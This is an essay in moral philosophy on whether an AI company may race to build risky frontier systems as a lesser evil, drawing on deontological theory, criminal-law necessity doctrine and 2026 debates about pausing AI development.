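Kowalczyk's main example shows how powerful this reply is. Three people are each inside a suitcase, and nobody knows who is in which. A trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Toppling the third suitcase onto the track would stop the trolley but kill the person inside. This uses someone as a means and saves only two people, far short of the 100 that Gordon-Solmon and Pummer suggest would justify such a killing. But it cuts each person's chance of death from two in three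 to one in three. If asked, all three would presumably tell us to do it.

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that in cases like this we should do what is best in expectation for everyone. It is fine to act in one person's expected interests when dealing with her alone, and many such dealings can add up to a dealing with a group. Kowalczyk describes a version with a second track and three buttons, each of which moves one person to the matching suitcase beside that track. Pressing a person's button halves her chance of death without affecting the others, and pressing all three has the same result as toppling the suitcase in the original case. If pressing each button is right, it is hard to see how pressing all of them could be wrong. Kowalczyk objects that whether we should press one button may depend on what we will do with the others, but he offers a more complicated argument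 for the same conclusion.

Johann Frick reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that we must be able to justify an act to each person it affects. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains and criticizes his argument. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless we give them a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will probably die. If Ann were the only child, we might value a healthy life at 10, life with a paralyzed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine would then be worth 8 to her and the second 9.99, so we should choose the second. The same reasoning applies to every other child. Even if a child dies, we can say that "we did what was in your own best interest".

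Frick would not say this about a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whom we could identify in advance. Those children would have no chance of benefiting, and choosing that vaccine would sacrifice them for the rest. Firm A's leaders can say that they have no such victims, so they can offer the same justification to every person alive.

If this is right, the reason for demanding a high ratio no longer applies. Nozick thought constraints protect us from sacrifices that bring us no compensating good, but here the person who bears the risk also receives the good. A surgeon doesn't need a three-to-one ratio before operating. If her patient agrees, cutting his risk of death from 18% to 16% may be enough.

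Firm A's case even avoids the main objections to Hare and Frick. Rüger imagines 26 hostages in glass boxes, one much weaker than the rest. A villain will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured. If nobody knows who is in the weak box, killing that person is better for each hostage in expectation (9.62 against 9.52 on Rüger's scale). Frick's view therefore seems to permit killing one person to spare the others a fairly minor harm, which is what people who reject adding up small benefits wanted to avoid.

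Kowalczyk's objection is about what happens when we learn more. Suppose we have to start pushing a lever at noon to topple the suitcase at 1:15, and at one o'clock we find out who is inside. Pushing is in everyone's interest at noon, but at one o'clock it is no longer in the interest of the person on the footbridge. A deontologist who permitted pushing because it was in everyone's interest then has to stop. The two people on the track die anyway, and the third has been terrified for nothing. Kowalczyk concludes that we can't combine constraints with a general duty to do what is best for everyone, and he would give up the constraints.

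Both objections apply only if some people survive at others' expense. If everyone lives or dies together, nobody is in the weak box, and nobody could later discover that a particular person must die for the others.

Some deontologists would still say no. Kowalczyk cites Kamm and Alexander for the view that the prohibition on doing or intending harm applies even when the act is in everyone's interest. But a constraint that left every person it protects more likely to die would be hard to defend to those people. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, a post on the blog Hands and Cities, raises this objection to the distinction between doing and allowing harm, on the grounds that the distinction doesn't matter in the right way to the potential victims. If Firm A really did lower everyone's risk, and nothing else was relevant, the reply would succeed.

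### Does everyone really gain?

A forum post from May 2026, *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, argues that everyone in the suitcases "would rationally vote for you to push them". But Firm A has not held a vote. There is no time to consult the people in a trolley's path, whereas a developer has years to seek permission, at least from governments. A surgeon who had plenty of time to ask her patient could not excuse operating without his consent by saying that he would have agreed.

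In *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* (2020), Kieran Setiya argues that our ignorance of who will die affects the ethics of killing. According to Kowalczyk, Setiya thinks we are permitted but not required to topple the suitcase, because it is hard to weigh a person's interest in surviving against her autonomy. Setiya also thinks such an intervention is easier to justify in the life of a relative or close friend. Firm A is intervening in the lives of strangers, some of whom would rather face a slightly higher risk than let a private company gamble with their lives.

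Kowalczyk replies that the same answer seems right if the suitcases contain children too young to have autonomy, and that if someone values autonomy enough, losing it already makes her prospects worse. That seems fair, but the disagreement is then about how much worse. Someone who cares a lot about having a say might lose more from Firm A's decision than she gains from two percentage points of safety. Requiring unanimous consent would go too far, since one person's refusal would leave everyone else with the higher risk, but Firm A can't claim the benefits of consent without trying to get it.

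Making a profit doesn't by itself make Firm A's conduct wrong, just as being paid doesn't make a surgeon's operations wrong. But the profits can't count toward the justification, which depends entirely on what the people at risk gain. Suppose Firm A could reduce its own system's risk from 10% to 9% by giving up some revenue, without losing its place in the race. Everyone's risk would fall by another 0.6 percentage points, or about 48 million fewer expected deaths. If the firm kept the money, it couldn't justify the additional risk by pointing to Firm B, because it would be imposing that risk for its own benefit. The justification therefore covers only the risk that Firm A has to impose to reduce the total.

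Endörfer notes in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that people often treat compensation as necessary to justify risky but socially beneficial activities. Nobody could collect it after an extinction, so Firm A would have to pay it beforehand, perhaps as a share of its profits.

Timing creates a bigger problem, because it can leave some people worse off. Suppose Firm A's entry makes the system arrive in three years instead of eight, and a woman of 80 has a 90% chance of living another three years and a 50% chance of living another eight. If Firm A enters, her chance of dying because of AI is 0.9 × 16%, or 14.4%. If it abstains, her chance is 0.5 × 18%, or 9%. Firm A's entry therefore makes her more likely to die this way, even though it makes the world safer overall.

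A child of ten who would otherwise live another 70 years may still gain, since she can expect about 59.3 more years if Firm A enters and 58.8 if it abstains. A person with a fatal illness might want the system even sooner, hoping it would find a cure. So people's interests conflict, even though the catastrophe would kill everyone alive at the time.

Once that happens, Firm A can't rely on having done what was best for each person. When people's claims conflict, Frick would satisfy the strongest individual claim. In his example, we can rescue one trapped miner or use the money to cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 others from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, although we would expect the safer mine to save two lives. He admits that with 1,000 other miners, and so 20 more expected deaths, the loss of life might be too great to ignore. In Firm A's case, it is unclear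 whose claim is strongest, because the old woman faces the larger change in her chance of being killed but the child has far more years to lose.

The most damaging doubt is about the estimate. People gain from Firm A's entry only if it actually lowers their risk, and the 18% and 16% are Firm A's own figures. Rüger says that Frick is concerned with probabilities relative to what we know, and Kowalczyk suggests judging a person's prospects by the best available information. Under either standard, Firm A would have to consider what independent experts and its rivals know, not just what its leaders believe. Its leaders have a financial interest in the answer, and, as we saw earlier, slight optimism about themselves could account for the whole two-point difference.

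Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would make the standard stricter still. He thinks we should discount people's complaints according to objective risk, not our ignorance. If the design of Firm A's system already determines whether it will kill everyone, the firm's 10% estimate may mostly reflect what its engineers don't know. If the system was in fact deadly, people would then have a complaint at close to full strength, even if the engineers were honestly uncertain.

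A less strict approach would require strong evidence before anyone may act. Lazar's *In dubious battle* considers applying something like the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt to killing under uncertainty, but rejects this in favor of fitting deontological ethics into decision theory, which allows for degrees of doubt. Firm A would clearly fail the criminal standard. Under decision theory, it could count the small expected gain, but it would also have to count the chance that its entry makes everyone less safe.

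If independent experts agreed that Firm A would cut the risk from 18% to 8%, the reply would hold despite most of these doubts, because almost everyone would be better off even if the estimate were far off. It doesn't hold when the gain is two percentage points and only the people who want to build have calculated it. Even a reliable gain would show only that building is better than abstaining, and Firm A may have less harmful options than either.

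### Extinction against domination

The argument about rival states depends on comparing a risk of extinction with a risk of domination. Suppose that if American developers abstain, there is a 30% chance that an authoritarian state uses AI to dominate the world and a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. If they race, the chance of domination falls to 10% but the chance of extinction rises to 15%. Racing would then reduce the risk of domination by 20 percentage points while adding five points to the risk of extinction.

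If domination were as bad as extinction, the ratio would be four to one, much better than Firm A's. If it were only a quarter as bad, the developers would achieve nothing by racing. To reach a ratio of three to one, they would have to believe that domination is at least three quarters as bad as extinction.

It is hard to establish that the risk is the lesser evil. Most people who live under dictatorships have lives worth living, and past dictatorships have ended, while extinction is permanent. But a government with advanced AI might never lose power, and it might kill or torture people on a scale that no earlier tyranny could. The word "domination" covers both a harsh but bearable regime and something many people would consider worse than death.

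We can still compare the risks of extinction and tyranny in extreme cases. It would be reasonable to accept a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction to prevent certain and permanent tyranny, and unreasonable to accept a 50% chance of extinction to reduce the risk of temporary tyranny from 2% to 1%. Between these extremes, the reasons on each side may be only roughly balanced, like the reasons for becoming a lawyer or a philosopher. In that case, a slightly better chance of avoiding tyranny would not settle the question.

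Even if domination and extinction are roughly as bad as each other, or hard to compare, that doesn't justify imposing one to prevent the other. The developers would still have to overcome the right to life. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think rough balance leaves us free to act or refrain, but they mean a balance between the good of saving lives and the full weight of that right.

The reply about the same people is also weaker here. Someone who would rather die than live under tyranny may risk her own life to avoid it, but that doesn't entitle her to risk the lives of people who feel differently. More than a billion people already live under authoritarian governments. A Chinese citizen might lose something if her government ruled the world, particularly if AI made it less dependent on its citizens. But she would gain much less than an American from preventing this, and she would bear the same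 additional risk of extinction, so American developers could not honestly tell her they were racing for her benefit. For people in her position, racing is much closer to turning the trolley toward the workman, and the developers would need the high ratio that deontologists demand when one group bears a risk for another's sake.

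## Looking for a less harmful option

A surgeon who can lower a patient's risk of death from 18% to 16% by operating should not operate if a course of pills would lower it to 14%. Operating is safer than no treatment, but it exposes the patient to a risk he could avoid. A lesser-evil justification therefore requires necessity, meaning that the agent has no less harmful way to prevent the greater evil. In the example so far, Firm A can only enter the race or abstain. Real developers have other choices, and if one of them is safer than entering, the fact that entering is safer than abstaining does not justify entering.

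### The choice of evils in criminal law

The necessity defense in law includes this requirement. Morawetz's *Justification*, an encyclopedia article on the defense, describes someone who destroys private property to make a firebreak against a forest fire. He does the damage deliberately, but he has a defense because he chose the lesser evil. He would lose it if he knew of a less destructive way to stop the fire. Despite its name, the defense does not require that he had no choice. A developer who says that competitors leave it no choice is pleading something closer to duress, which lawyers generally treat as an excuse.

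The best-known wording of the defense is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. It justifies conduct that a person "believes to be necessary to avoid an evil to himself or another", on three conditions. The evil he avoids must be "greater than that sought to be prevented by the law defining the offense". The specific situation must not already be covered by other law, and the legislature must not have plainly intended to exclude the defense. The last two conditions keep defendants from reopening a choice that legislators have already made. If Congress considered the argument about rivals and then banned the kind of system Firm A wants to build, Firm A's leaders could not plead necessity just because they still found the argument convincing.

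Under the Code, a theatergoer who attacks an actor because he mistakenly thinks he is preventing a real stabbing may still have the defense. But if he was reckless or negligent in judging that he had to act, he can't use it against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence. By this standard, Firm A's leaders would not have to be right about Firm B, but they would need to have examined the alternatives carefully.

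Legislators have been warier of the defense than scholars. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any version of it, and that the states with one restrict it heavily. Hawaii's *Choice of evils* statute copies the Code almost word for word but covers only "imminent" harm. New York also requires that the emergency arise through no fault of the defendant and that the injury he avoids clearly outweigh the one he causes. A two-point advantage that depends on Firm A's own estimates would hardly meet that last requirement. Requiring imminence makes sense because people with more time usually have more options, and a developer may have years to look for them, unlike a hiker caught in an ice storm.

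In the most famous case on the subject, *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), England's Queen's Bench Division refused the defense. Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens were adrift in an open boat after a storm when they killed Richard Parker, a weak and unresisting boy, and ate him. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that the boy would probably have died before they did. The judges still held that this was murder. They reasoned that a ship might have picked the men up the next day, or might never have come, and in either case the killing would have achieved nothing. Delivering the judgment, Lord Coleridge asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He thought it dangerous to leave the decision to the person who would benefit from it.

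The ruling doesn't apply directly to Firm A. According to Morawetz, most modern American statutes on necessity allow the defense even for homicide, for example when one death prevents several. Dudley and Stephens also took away whatever chance the boy had to save themselves, whereas Firm A's leaders run the same risk as everyone else and claim to be reducing it. But Coleridge's question is awkward for them, because they expect to profit from building and have decided for themselves that it is necessary. Like the two sailors, they also don't know whether help is coming, such as a treaty, a new law or a change of policy at Firm B.

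### Staying just behind the frontier

Suppose Firm A keeps a strong research team and sells useful products, but lets Firm B reach each new level of capability first. Firm B still has a 90% chance of building the dangerous system. It is in less of a hurry, though, and it adopts some of Firm A's safety methods, so the risk from its system falls from 20% to about 15.6%. The total risk is then 14%. The earlier example also included a version in which Firm A abstained, explained why in public and thereby made Firm B more careful. That gives Firm A four options:

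| What Firm A does | Risk that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| Abstains without explanation | 18% |
| Enters the race | 16% |
| Abstains and explains why in public | 15.3% |
| Stays just behind the frontier | 14% |

Entering is safer than abstaining quietly, but it fails the necessity test because two other options are safer still. Compared with staying behind, entering adds two percentage points of risk, since Firm A imposes eight points and prevents only six. Those same eight points prevented ten when the alternative was quiet abstention.

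Staying behind is safer than entering if it brings the risk from Firm B's system below the earlier break-even point of about 17.8%. A deontologist might prefer staying behind even if the effect were smaller. If the total risk from staying behind were 17%, entering would still be one point safer, but Firm A would be preventing nine points of risk by imposing eight, far short of the three-to-one ratio that some deontologists might require.

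Amodei has conceded that a company can influence its rivals from behind the leader, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz uses this concession against him, arguing that by racing to the frontier, Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety improvements don't justify the added racing.

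But a follower can also do harm, because a close and hostile second team gives the leader a reason to cut its precautions, as in the 2013 racing model. So Firm A would have to convince Firm B that it meant to stay behind, which might be difficult if Firm A was hiring the same engineers and buying the same chips.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) proposed a rule that would make such restraint visible: whichever company has the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. Another company could still use the model to overtake the leader, so Willison isn't quite right that the frontier would, by definition, not advance. He doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he has a point about companies that do. The leading company could give up its own best research tool without waiting for anyone's agreement, and it would lose its lead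 only if another company did better.

### Safety research without frontier training

Firm A could also stop training frontier systems and concentrate on making other people's systems safe. Anthropic has long held that some safety research needs frontier models. An experiment described in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic post, gives some support to both this view and the opposing one. It tested how well people and AI agents could get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of agents running on Claude closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

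Many universities and nonprofits could afford an experiment like that without training a frontier model. But the agents ran on a model that somebody had trained, and the result did not fully carry over to full-size production models. This suggests that safety researchers need access to frontier systems, though it doesn't show that their employer has to build them.

Outside access is becoming more common. Amodei says that Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees, and that a White House accord has encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same. If Firm B accepted such evaluators, Firm A's researchers could study Firm B's models without competing with it. A careless company might refuse or hide its most worrying models, which would rule this option out, but Firm A would have to ask to find out.

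### Slowing down together

In the same June post, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would need several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thinks this would be harder than arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever cheats could take the lead. Countries have built verification systems before, such as the one for the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but those took decades.

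A conditional pause avoids the usual objection to stopping, since no careless rival can take over while everyone has stopped. A company also loses nothing by offering one if the others refuse. But Anthropic only said what it expected it would do, without specifying what would trigger a pause or who would decide. More definite proposals already existed, such as the scheme Alaga and Schuett described in *Coordinated pausing* in 2023. Under that scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and similar models. The other developers learn of the result and stop their similar work too, and everyone resumes only after adequate safety measures are in place. Companies could do this under public pressure alone, by agreement, through a shared auditor or because the law required it. A major obstacle was antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

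In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" in an interview with Nolan.

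OpenAI had argued in June that no single company should decide the pace of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* quotes its view that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. In September, however, five state legislators called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with third parties able to verify it, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could respond (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

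Firm A can't bring about a joint slowdown by itself, so the fact that one would be safer doesn't show that building is unnecessary. But while it builds, it can make a slowdown more likely by publishing the exact conditions under which it would stop, opening its computing centers to inspectors, and asking the authorities whether antitrust law permits an agreement. If it builds without taking these steps, it imposes more risk than it needs to. Its options will also change, so it has to keep looking for better ones.

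A company can also back legislation from any position in the race. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development, limit the speed at which AI is used to improve AI, and let states go further in most areas. In Firm A's case, a law that stopped Firm B from rushing would reduce the total risk with both firms in the race from 16% to 14%. Entering would then be as safe as staying behind, though Firm A would still be imposing some of the risk itself. A developer who claims it must race because its rivals are reckless therefore has good reason to support binding rules for all of them, and its argument is hard to believe if it lobbies against them.

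### What one developer can do alone

Companies mostly reply that acting alone doesn't work. Anthropic said in June that a pause by one company was "achievable immediately" but would accomplish much less than a joint one, putting another company in front without starting the wider discussion that the world needs. Quartz reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, speaking on CNN, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. But the pauses that summer showed that a company can pause its own development.

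This reply counts somewhat against a long pause by one company and against abstaining altogether, but much less against the other options. A company can stay just behind the frontier, support a law, or make a conditional promise without anyone else's cooperation. It could even pause for a few months, see whether its rivals and governments respond, and start again if they don't.

Anthropic has since tried a limited version of this. On November 30, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to allow time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. No security incident had forced the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a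 race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help make later models more capable.

Critics welcomed these steps but thought they would gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects using a model of AI progress, and stressed that some of the results were highly uncertain:

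| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run, with other research continuing | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research |
| 60–90 day waiting period, as in Amodei's proposed law | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research |

Amodei was comparing the six weeks with his company's lead, while Lifland was estimating how much later the danger would arrive. If Lifland is right that the effect was small because research continued, Anthropic may have lost less than six weeks of its lead. The delay may still have been worthwhile for the security work, but it doesn't show what would happen to a company that stopped its research too.

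Anthropic would continue development until others verifiably agree to stop, whereas Lifland would pause first. He would halt AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down at home can't be enough. His plan is mainly for a country, and a single company could carry out only part of it. Still, fear of China doesn't automatically rule out pausing first, because a pause can be reversed if China doesn't respond.

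Finally, people at a frontier company can quit and campaign against the race. Some evidence suggests that insiders are persuasive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes how calls for a slowdown spread from skeptics and academics to the companies' own founders and chief scientists. But those insiders had not quit. An OpenAI staff member who signed the July letter wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" while still working there. An engineer can therefore campaign without resigning, although she may be less free to criticize her employer and easier to accuse of hypocrisy.

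A whole company quitting would send a much stronger signal, since it would give up billions of dollars. In Firm A's case, that signal was enough to make abstaining safer than entering. Nobody knows whether a real company's departure would have the same effect, but that uncertainty doesn't prove the option would fail.

### An emergency of one's own making

Developers who say they must race because others are racing may have helped start the race. Criminal law usually limits the defense for people who helped create the emergency. Under section 3.02, someone who was "reckless or negligent in bringing about the situation requiring a choice of evils" loses the defense against any charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough to convict. Morawetz gives the example of a driver who knows his brakes are defective, swerves to avoid a pedestrian and hits a shop window. He was presumably right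 to swerve, but he is still liable for reckless damage.

Some states are harsher. *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson, 1985) describes a forest fire started by a camper's faulty muffler. If the camper's owner burns a firebreak to contain the fire, several states would deny him the defense to an arson charge, even if the faulty muffler was not his fault. Robinson finds much of the law on this subject irrational, and these statutes do seem to punish the owner for containing the fire. International law also bars a government from pleading necessity if it contributed to the emergency.

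DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, defends a milder rule. He discusses a man who may have stabbed his girlfriend with a broken bottle during a night of drinking, and who then drives her to the hospital while drunk. If the man did stab her, DeGirolami would presume that he can't plead necessity to drunk driving. He could overcome that presumption by showing that the evil he avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the one he chose. Under this rule, a developer that recklessly helped start the race might still be able to plead necessity if it reduced everyone's risk from 18% to 8%, but probably not if it reduced the risk only to 16%.

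A better approach is to judge the two acts separately. *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (Alexander, 2021) describes a case in which Alice wants to flood Ben's farm, so she blows up a dam upstream. The water will now destroy a town unless she diverts it onto the farm, and she does. Alexander thinks she was right to divert the water and may even have had a duty to, because she had put the town in danger. She is still guilty of blowing up the dam in order to flood the farm, even though she did the right thing afterwards.

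If Alexander is correct, a developer's part in starting the race doesn't settle what it should do now. If building is the least harmful option left, the developer should not abstain merely to make up for its past. But the emergency justifies only the decision to build now, and the developer is still responsible for helping to create the emergency. Bores and colleagues similarly write that the companies have a moral responsibility to address challenges "they have set in motion".

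Alice meant to cause a flood, whereas the founders of AI companies generally didn't want a dangerous race. A closer example from Alexander is a man who knows he may have a seizure but drives without taking his medication, loses consciousness and crashes. He is to blame for getting into the car, though not for what he does while unconscious. Similarly, a company that signs contracts it can pay for only by staying in the race can't later treat those contracts as an outside force that prevents it from stopping.

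Alice also blew up only one dam, while developers may keep creating new emergencies. If Firm A's latest model makes Firm B hurry, and Firm A then cites Firm B's haste as its reason for building the next one, Firm A is responding to a danger it partly caused. Its leaders could foresee this before each release, so they can't put all the blame on decisions from years ago or count the danger from their last model as a reason to build the next.

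A late entrant, Firm C, is in a better position in one respect, because the emergency was already under way and it had no part in starting the race. But its founders have a harder time showing that they need to enter. If Firm A is already at the frontier and reasonably careful, Firm C's founders could work there, advise governments or study existing models, and the world would still have a careful developer near the front. A third competitor might also make the other two hurry. Anthropic's founders fall between the two cases. OpenAI and Google were already competing when Anthropic was founded, but some of its founders had helped OpenAI scale its models.

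Firm C's advantage also doesn't last. If its arrival makes the others speed up, it contributes to the emergency from then on. Its founders would also have seen earlier companies decide that they would lose too much by stopping, so they would have less excuse for being surprised when the same thing happened to them.

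## When the evil to be prevented is another's wrongdoing

In the trolley case, a runaway machine kills five people if the pedestrian leaves the switch alone. If Firm A abstains, its rival, Firm B, kills nobody unless its people decide to build a dangerous system and release it, and they could still decide not to. This is a case of intervening agency, in which another person's free choice stands between someone's act or omission and the harm. If Firm B alone would be responsible for its choice, Firm A has a weaker case for endangering people to prevent it.

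### Abrams and the terrorists

Alan Gewirth made the strictest argument of this kind in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981, reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992). In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city with a nuclear bomb unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, even if thousands of innocent people die.

He doesn't think it is enough to say that Abrams doesn't intend those deaths. Industrialists who poison the environment don't intend to kill anyone either, and may boast of how much they add to the economy, but they are still responsible for deaths they had good reason to expect. It also isn't enough to say that Abrams merely lets people die, since anyone who can save a drowning man by throwing him a rope has a duty to throw it.

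Gewirth relies instead on what he calls the principle of the intervening action. When one person's act or omission leads to harm only because of what a second person then does, the first is not morally responsible for the harm if the second knew the relevant circumstances and either intended the harm or caused it recklessly. So if Abrams refuses and the bomb falls, only the terrorists are responsible. Gewirth applies the same principle to Martin Luther King Jr., whose critics blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed his civil rights demonstrations. Gewirth holds King's opponents responsible for those riots and deaths.

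The part about recklessness matters here because Firm B doesn't want to kill anyone. On Gewirth's principle, if Firm A abstains, Firm B is responsible for the whole 18% risk. If Firm A enters, it is responsible for the six points from its own system, and Firm B for the rest, including the two points it adds by rushing. Firm A's leaders would then choose between imposing six points of risk and none, and they couldn't excuse the six by saying that the total had fallen to 16%.

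However, Gewirth's argument doesn't support an absolute ban on building. *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of course notes from Pomona College, quotes the general right he defends, which protects innocent people from becoming "the intended victims of a homicidal project". Firm A has no such project and is more like the polluters, who are responsible for the deaths they cause but don't intend them.

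The principle also seems to excuse too much. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, concludes that it gives the wrong result both when Abrams refuses a much less important demand and when he gives in. If the terrorists had asked for only ten dollars, their bombing would still be an intervening action, but Abrams would be badly at fault for keeping his money. Gewirth says that we should obviously break a minor promise if someone will otherwise kill hostages, which is hard to explain if the hostages' deaths would be entirely the killer's responsibility. And if Abrams did torture his mother, his choice would be the intervening action between the terrorists' threat and her death, so the principle would seem to clear the terrorists of responsibility for it.

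The principle would also clear Firm A if a criminal used one of its models to make a biological weapon. Few people who object to dangerous AI would want to accept that, so they should be careful about using it against Firm A.

Blomberg gives a more plausible view in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, arguing that someone who causes another person's free act by intentionally creating the conditions for it can be fully to blame for that act without being the only one to blame. Both the terrorists and Abrams could then be fully to blame for the torture. Blomberg's argument doesn't show that Firm A is to blame for Firm B's haste, because Firm A doesn't intend to make Firm B rush. But if two people can each be fully to blame for the same harm, Firm A's leaders can't reduce their own blame just by showing how much blame Firm B deserves.

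### Jim and the captain

Jim's case, from Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, is harder for anyone who thinks we are responsible only for what we do ourselves. The captain of a group of soldiers offers Jim, a traveler, an honored guest's privilege of shooting one of twenty Indians, which would save the other nineteen. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. The hostages and the other villagers beg him to accept.

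Williams denies that Jim's refusal would make Pedro shoot. If the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Pedro has intentions of his own, so we misdescribe the situation if we treat him as the means by which Jim's refusal kills people. This argument is part of Williams's attack on negative responsibility, which he also makes through George's case. The remark about the captain also applies to Firm A's chief executive when she says that her competitors leave her no choice.

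But Williams doesn't think Jim can simply walk away. The victims' relatives could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the killings, and he couldn't answer that it was none of his business. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim. He doesn't fully explain why the difference between killing people and letting someone else kill them matters less here than in George's case. He asks how far our objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed, and how much it matters that the people in danger are actual and present.

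Perhaps harm that other people choose to do should count for less in our decisions than harm we do ourselves, but still count for something. Jim could apply a large discount of this kind and still do better by shooting. He would kill one person to prevent Pedro from killing twenty, so shooting is better as long as each killing by Pedro counts for more than a twentieth as much as a killing by Jim.

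Firm A has a much smaller margin. It imposes six points of risk to prevent eight, after subtracting the risk added by Firm B's extra haste. Entering is then better only if a risk that comes about through Firm B's choices counts for more than three quarters as much as one that Firm A imposes directly. So Firm A's leaders should abstain if they think that killing people is more than a third worse than failing to stop Firm B from killing them. Most deontologists think the difference is much larger.

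### A rival's threats and a rival's recklessness

Gewirth quotes the philosopher Philippa Foot's warning about cases like Abrams's. If we ought to do wrong whenever someone will otherwise do worse, anyone who wants us to do wrong need only threaten something worse. Gewirth adds that the threats may not stop after the first concession, as when Hitler took Austria, demanded Czechoslovakia at Munich and then demanded Poland. People who make such threats also can't be trusted to do what they promised in return.

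Firm B isn't threatening anyone, though. It doesn't want Firm A to build, and would presumably be glad if Firm A left the market. One of the best reasons to refuse a blackmailer is that refusing discourages blackmail, but leaving Firm B to build dangerous AI without competition from Firm A wouldn't discourage Firm B from building it.

Foot's worry still applies in a different form. If Firm A may build whenever this lowers the total risk, then how much danger it may create depends on how reckless its rival is. In the original example, the limit on its own system's chance of killing everyone was about 13.3%. Now suppose Firm B is twice as dangerous, and its system would have a 40% chance of killing everyone if Firm A abstained and a 50% chance in a race. Firm A could then build a system with a 26% chance of killing everyone and still correctly say that it was reducing the total risk, from 36%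 to 35.6%.

It's hard to believe that a worse rival could so easily make dangerous AI development acceptable. Someone who accepts lesser-evil justifications can still require a larger benefit as the risk the developer itself imposes rises, or set a limit on the risk any developer may impose, whatever its rivals do.

### Protecting people from wrongdoers

The harm to the twenty hostages is the same whether Pedro shoots them or a landslide buries them. McMahan (2010), in *Responsibility, Permissibility, and Vicarious Agency*, imagines that Jim knows twenty people will die unless he kills one, but doesn't know whether the danger comes from nature or from another person. Many people think it is more important to prevent wrongful harm than equal harm from natural causes, but McMahan says nobody thinks it is less important. So if Jim may kill one person to save twenty from a natural disaster, he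 may also do it to save them from the captain.

This argument seems right, and it means that the wrongness of Firm B's killings wouldn't make the people killed matter less. But it leaves open whether killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death, as deontologists usually think it is even when the death would come from a trolley or a landslide. That difference could justify the discount in Firm A's example without giving Firm B's free choice any special importance. Intervening agency is a weak reason for an additional discount, and Firm A's leaders can fairly object if a critic counts the same difference twice.

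They might also point out that we protect people from murderers all the time, but we normally do it by stopping the murderer, who is liable to some force because of what he is doing. A police officer may shoot a gunman who is about to kill a crowd, but she needs a much better justification for firing into the crowd. Similarly, someone who wanted to protect people from Firm B could report it to regulators, campaign for a law against its plans or try to cut off its supply of chips. Firm A instead proposes to protect people by endangering them itself. The duty to protect people from wrongdoers is therefore a much better reason to regulate Firm B than to compete with it.

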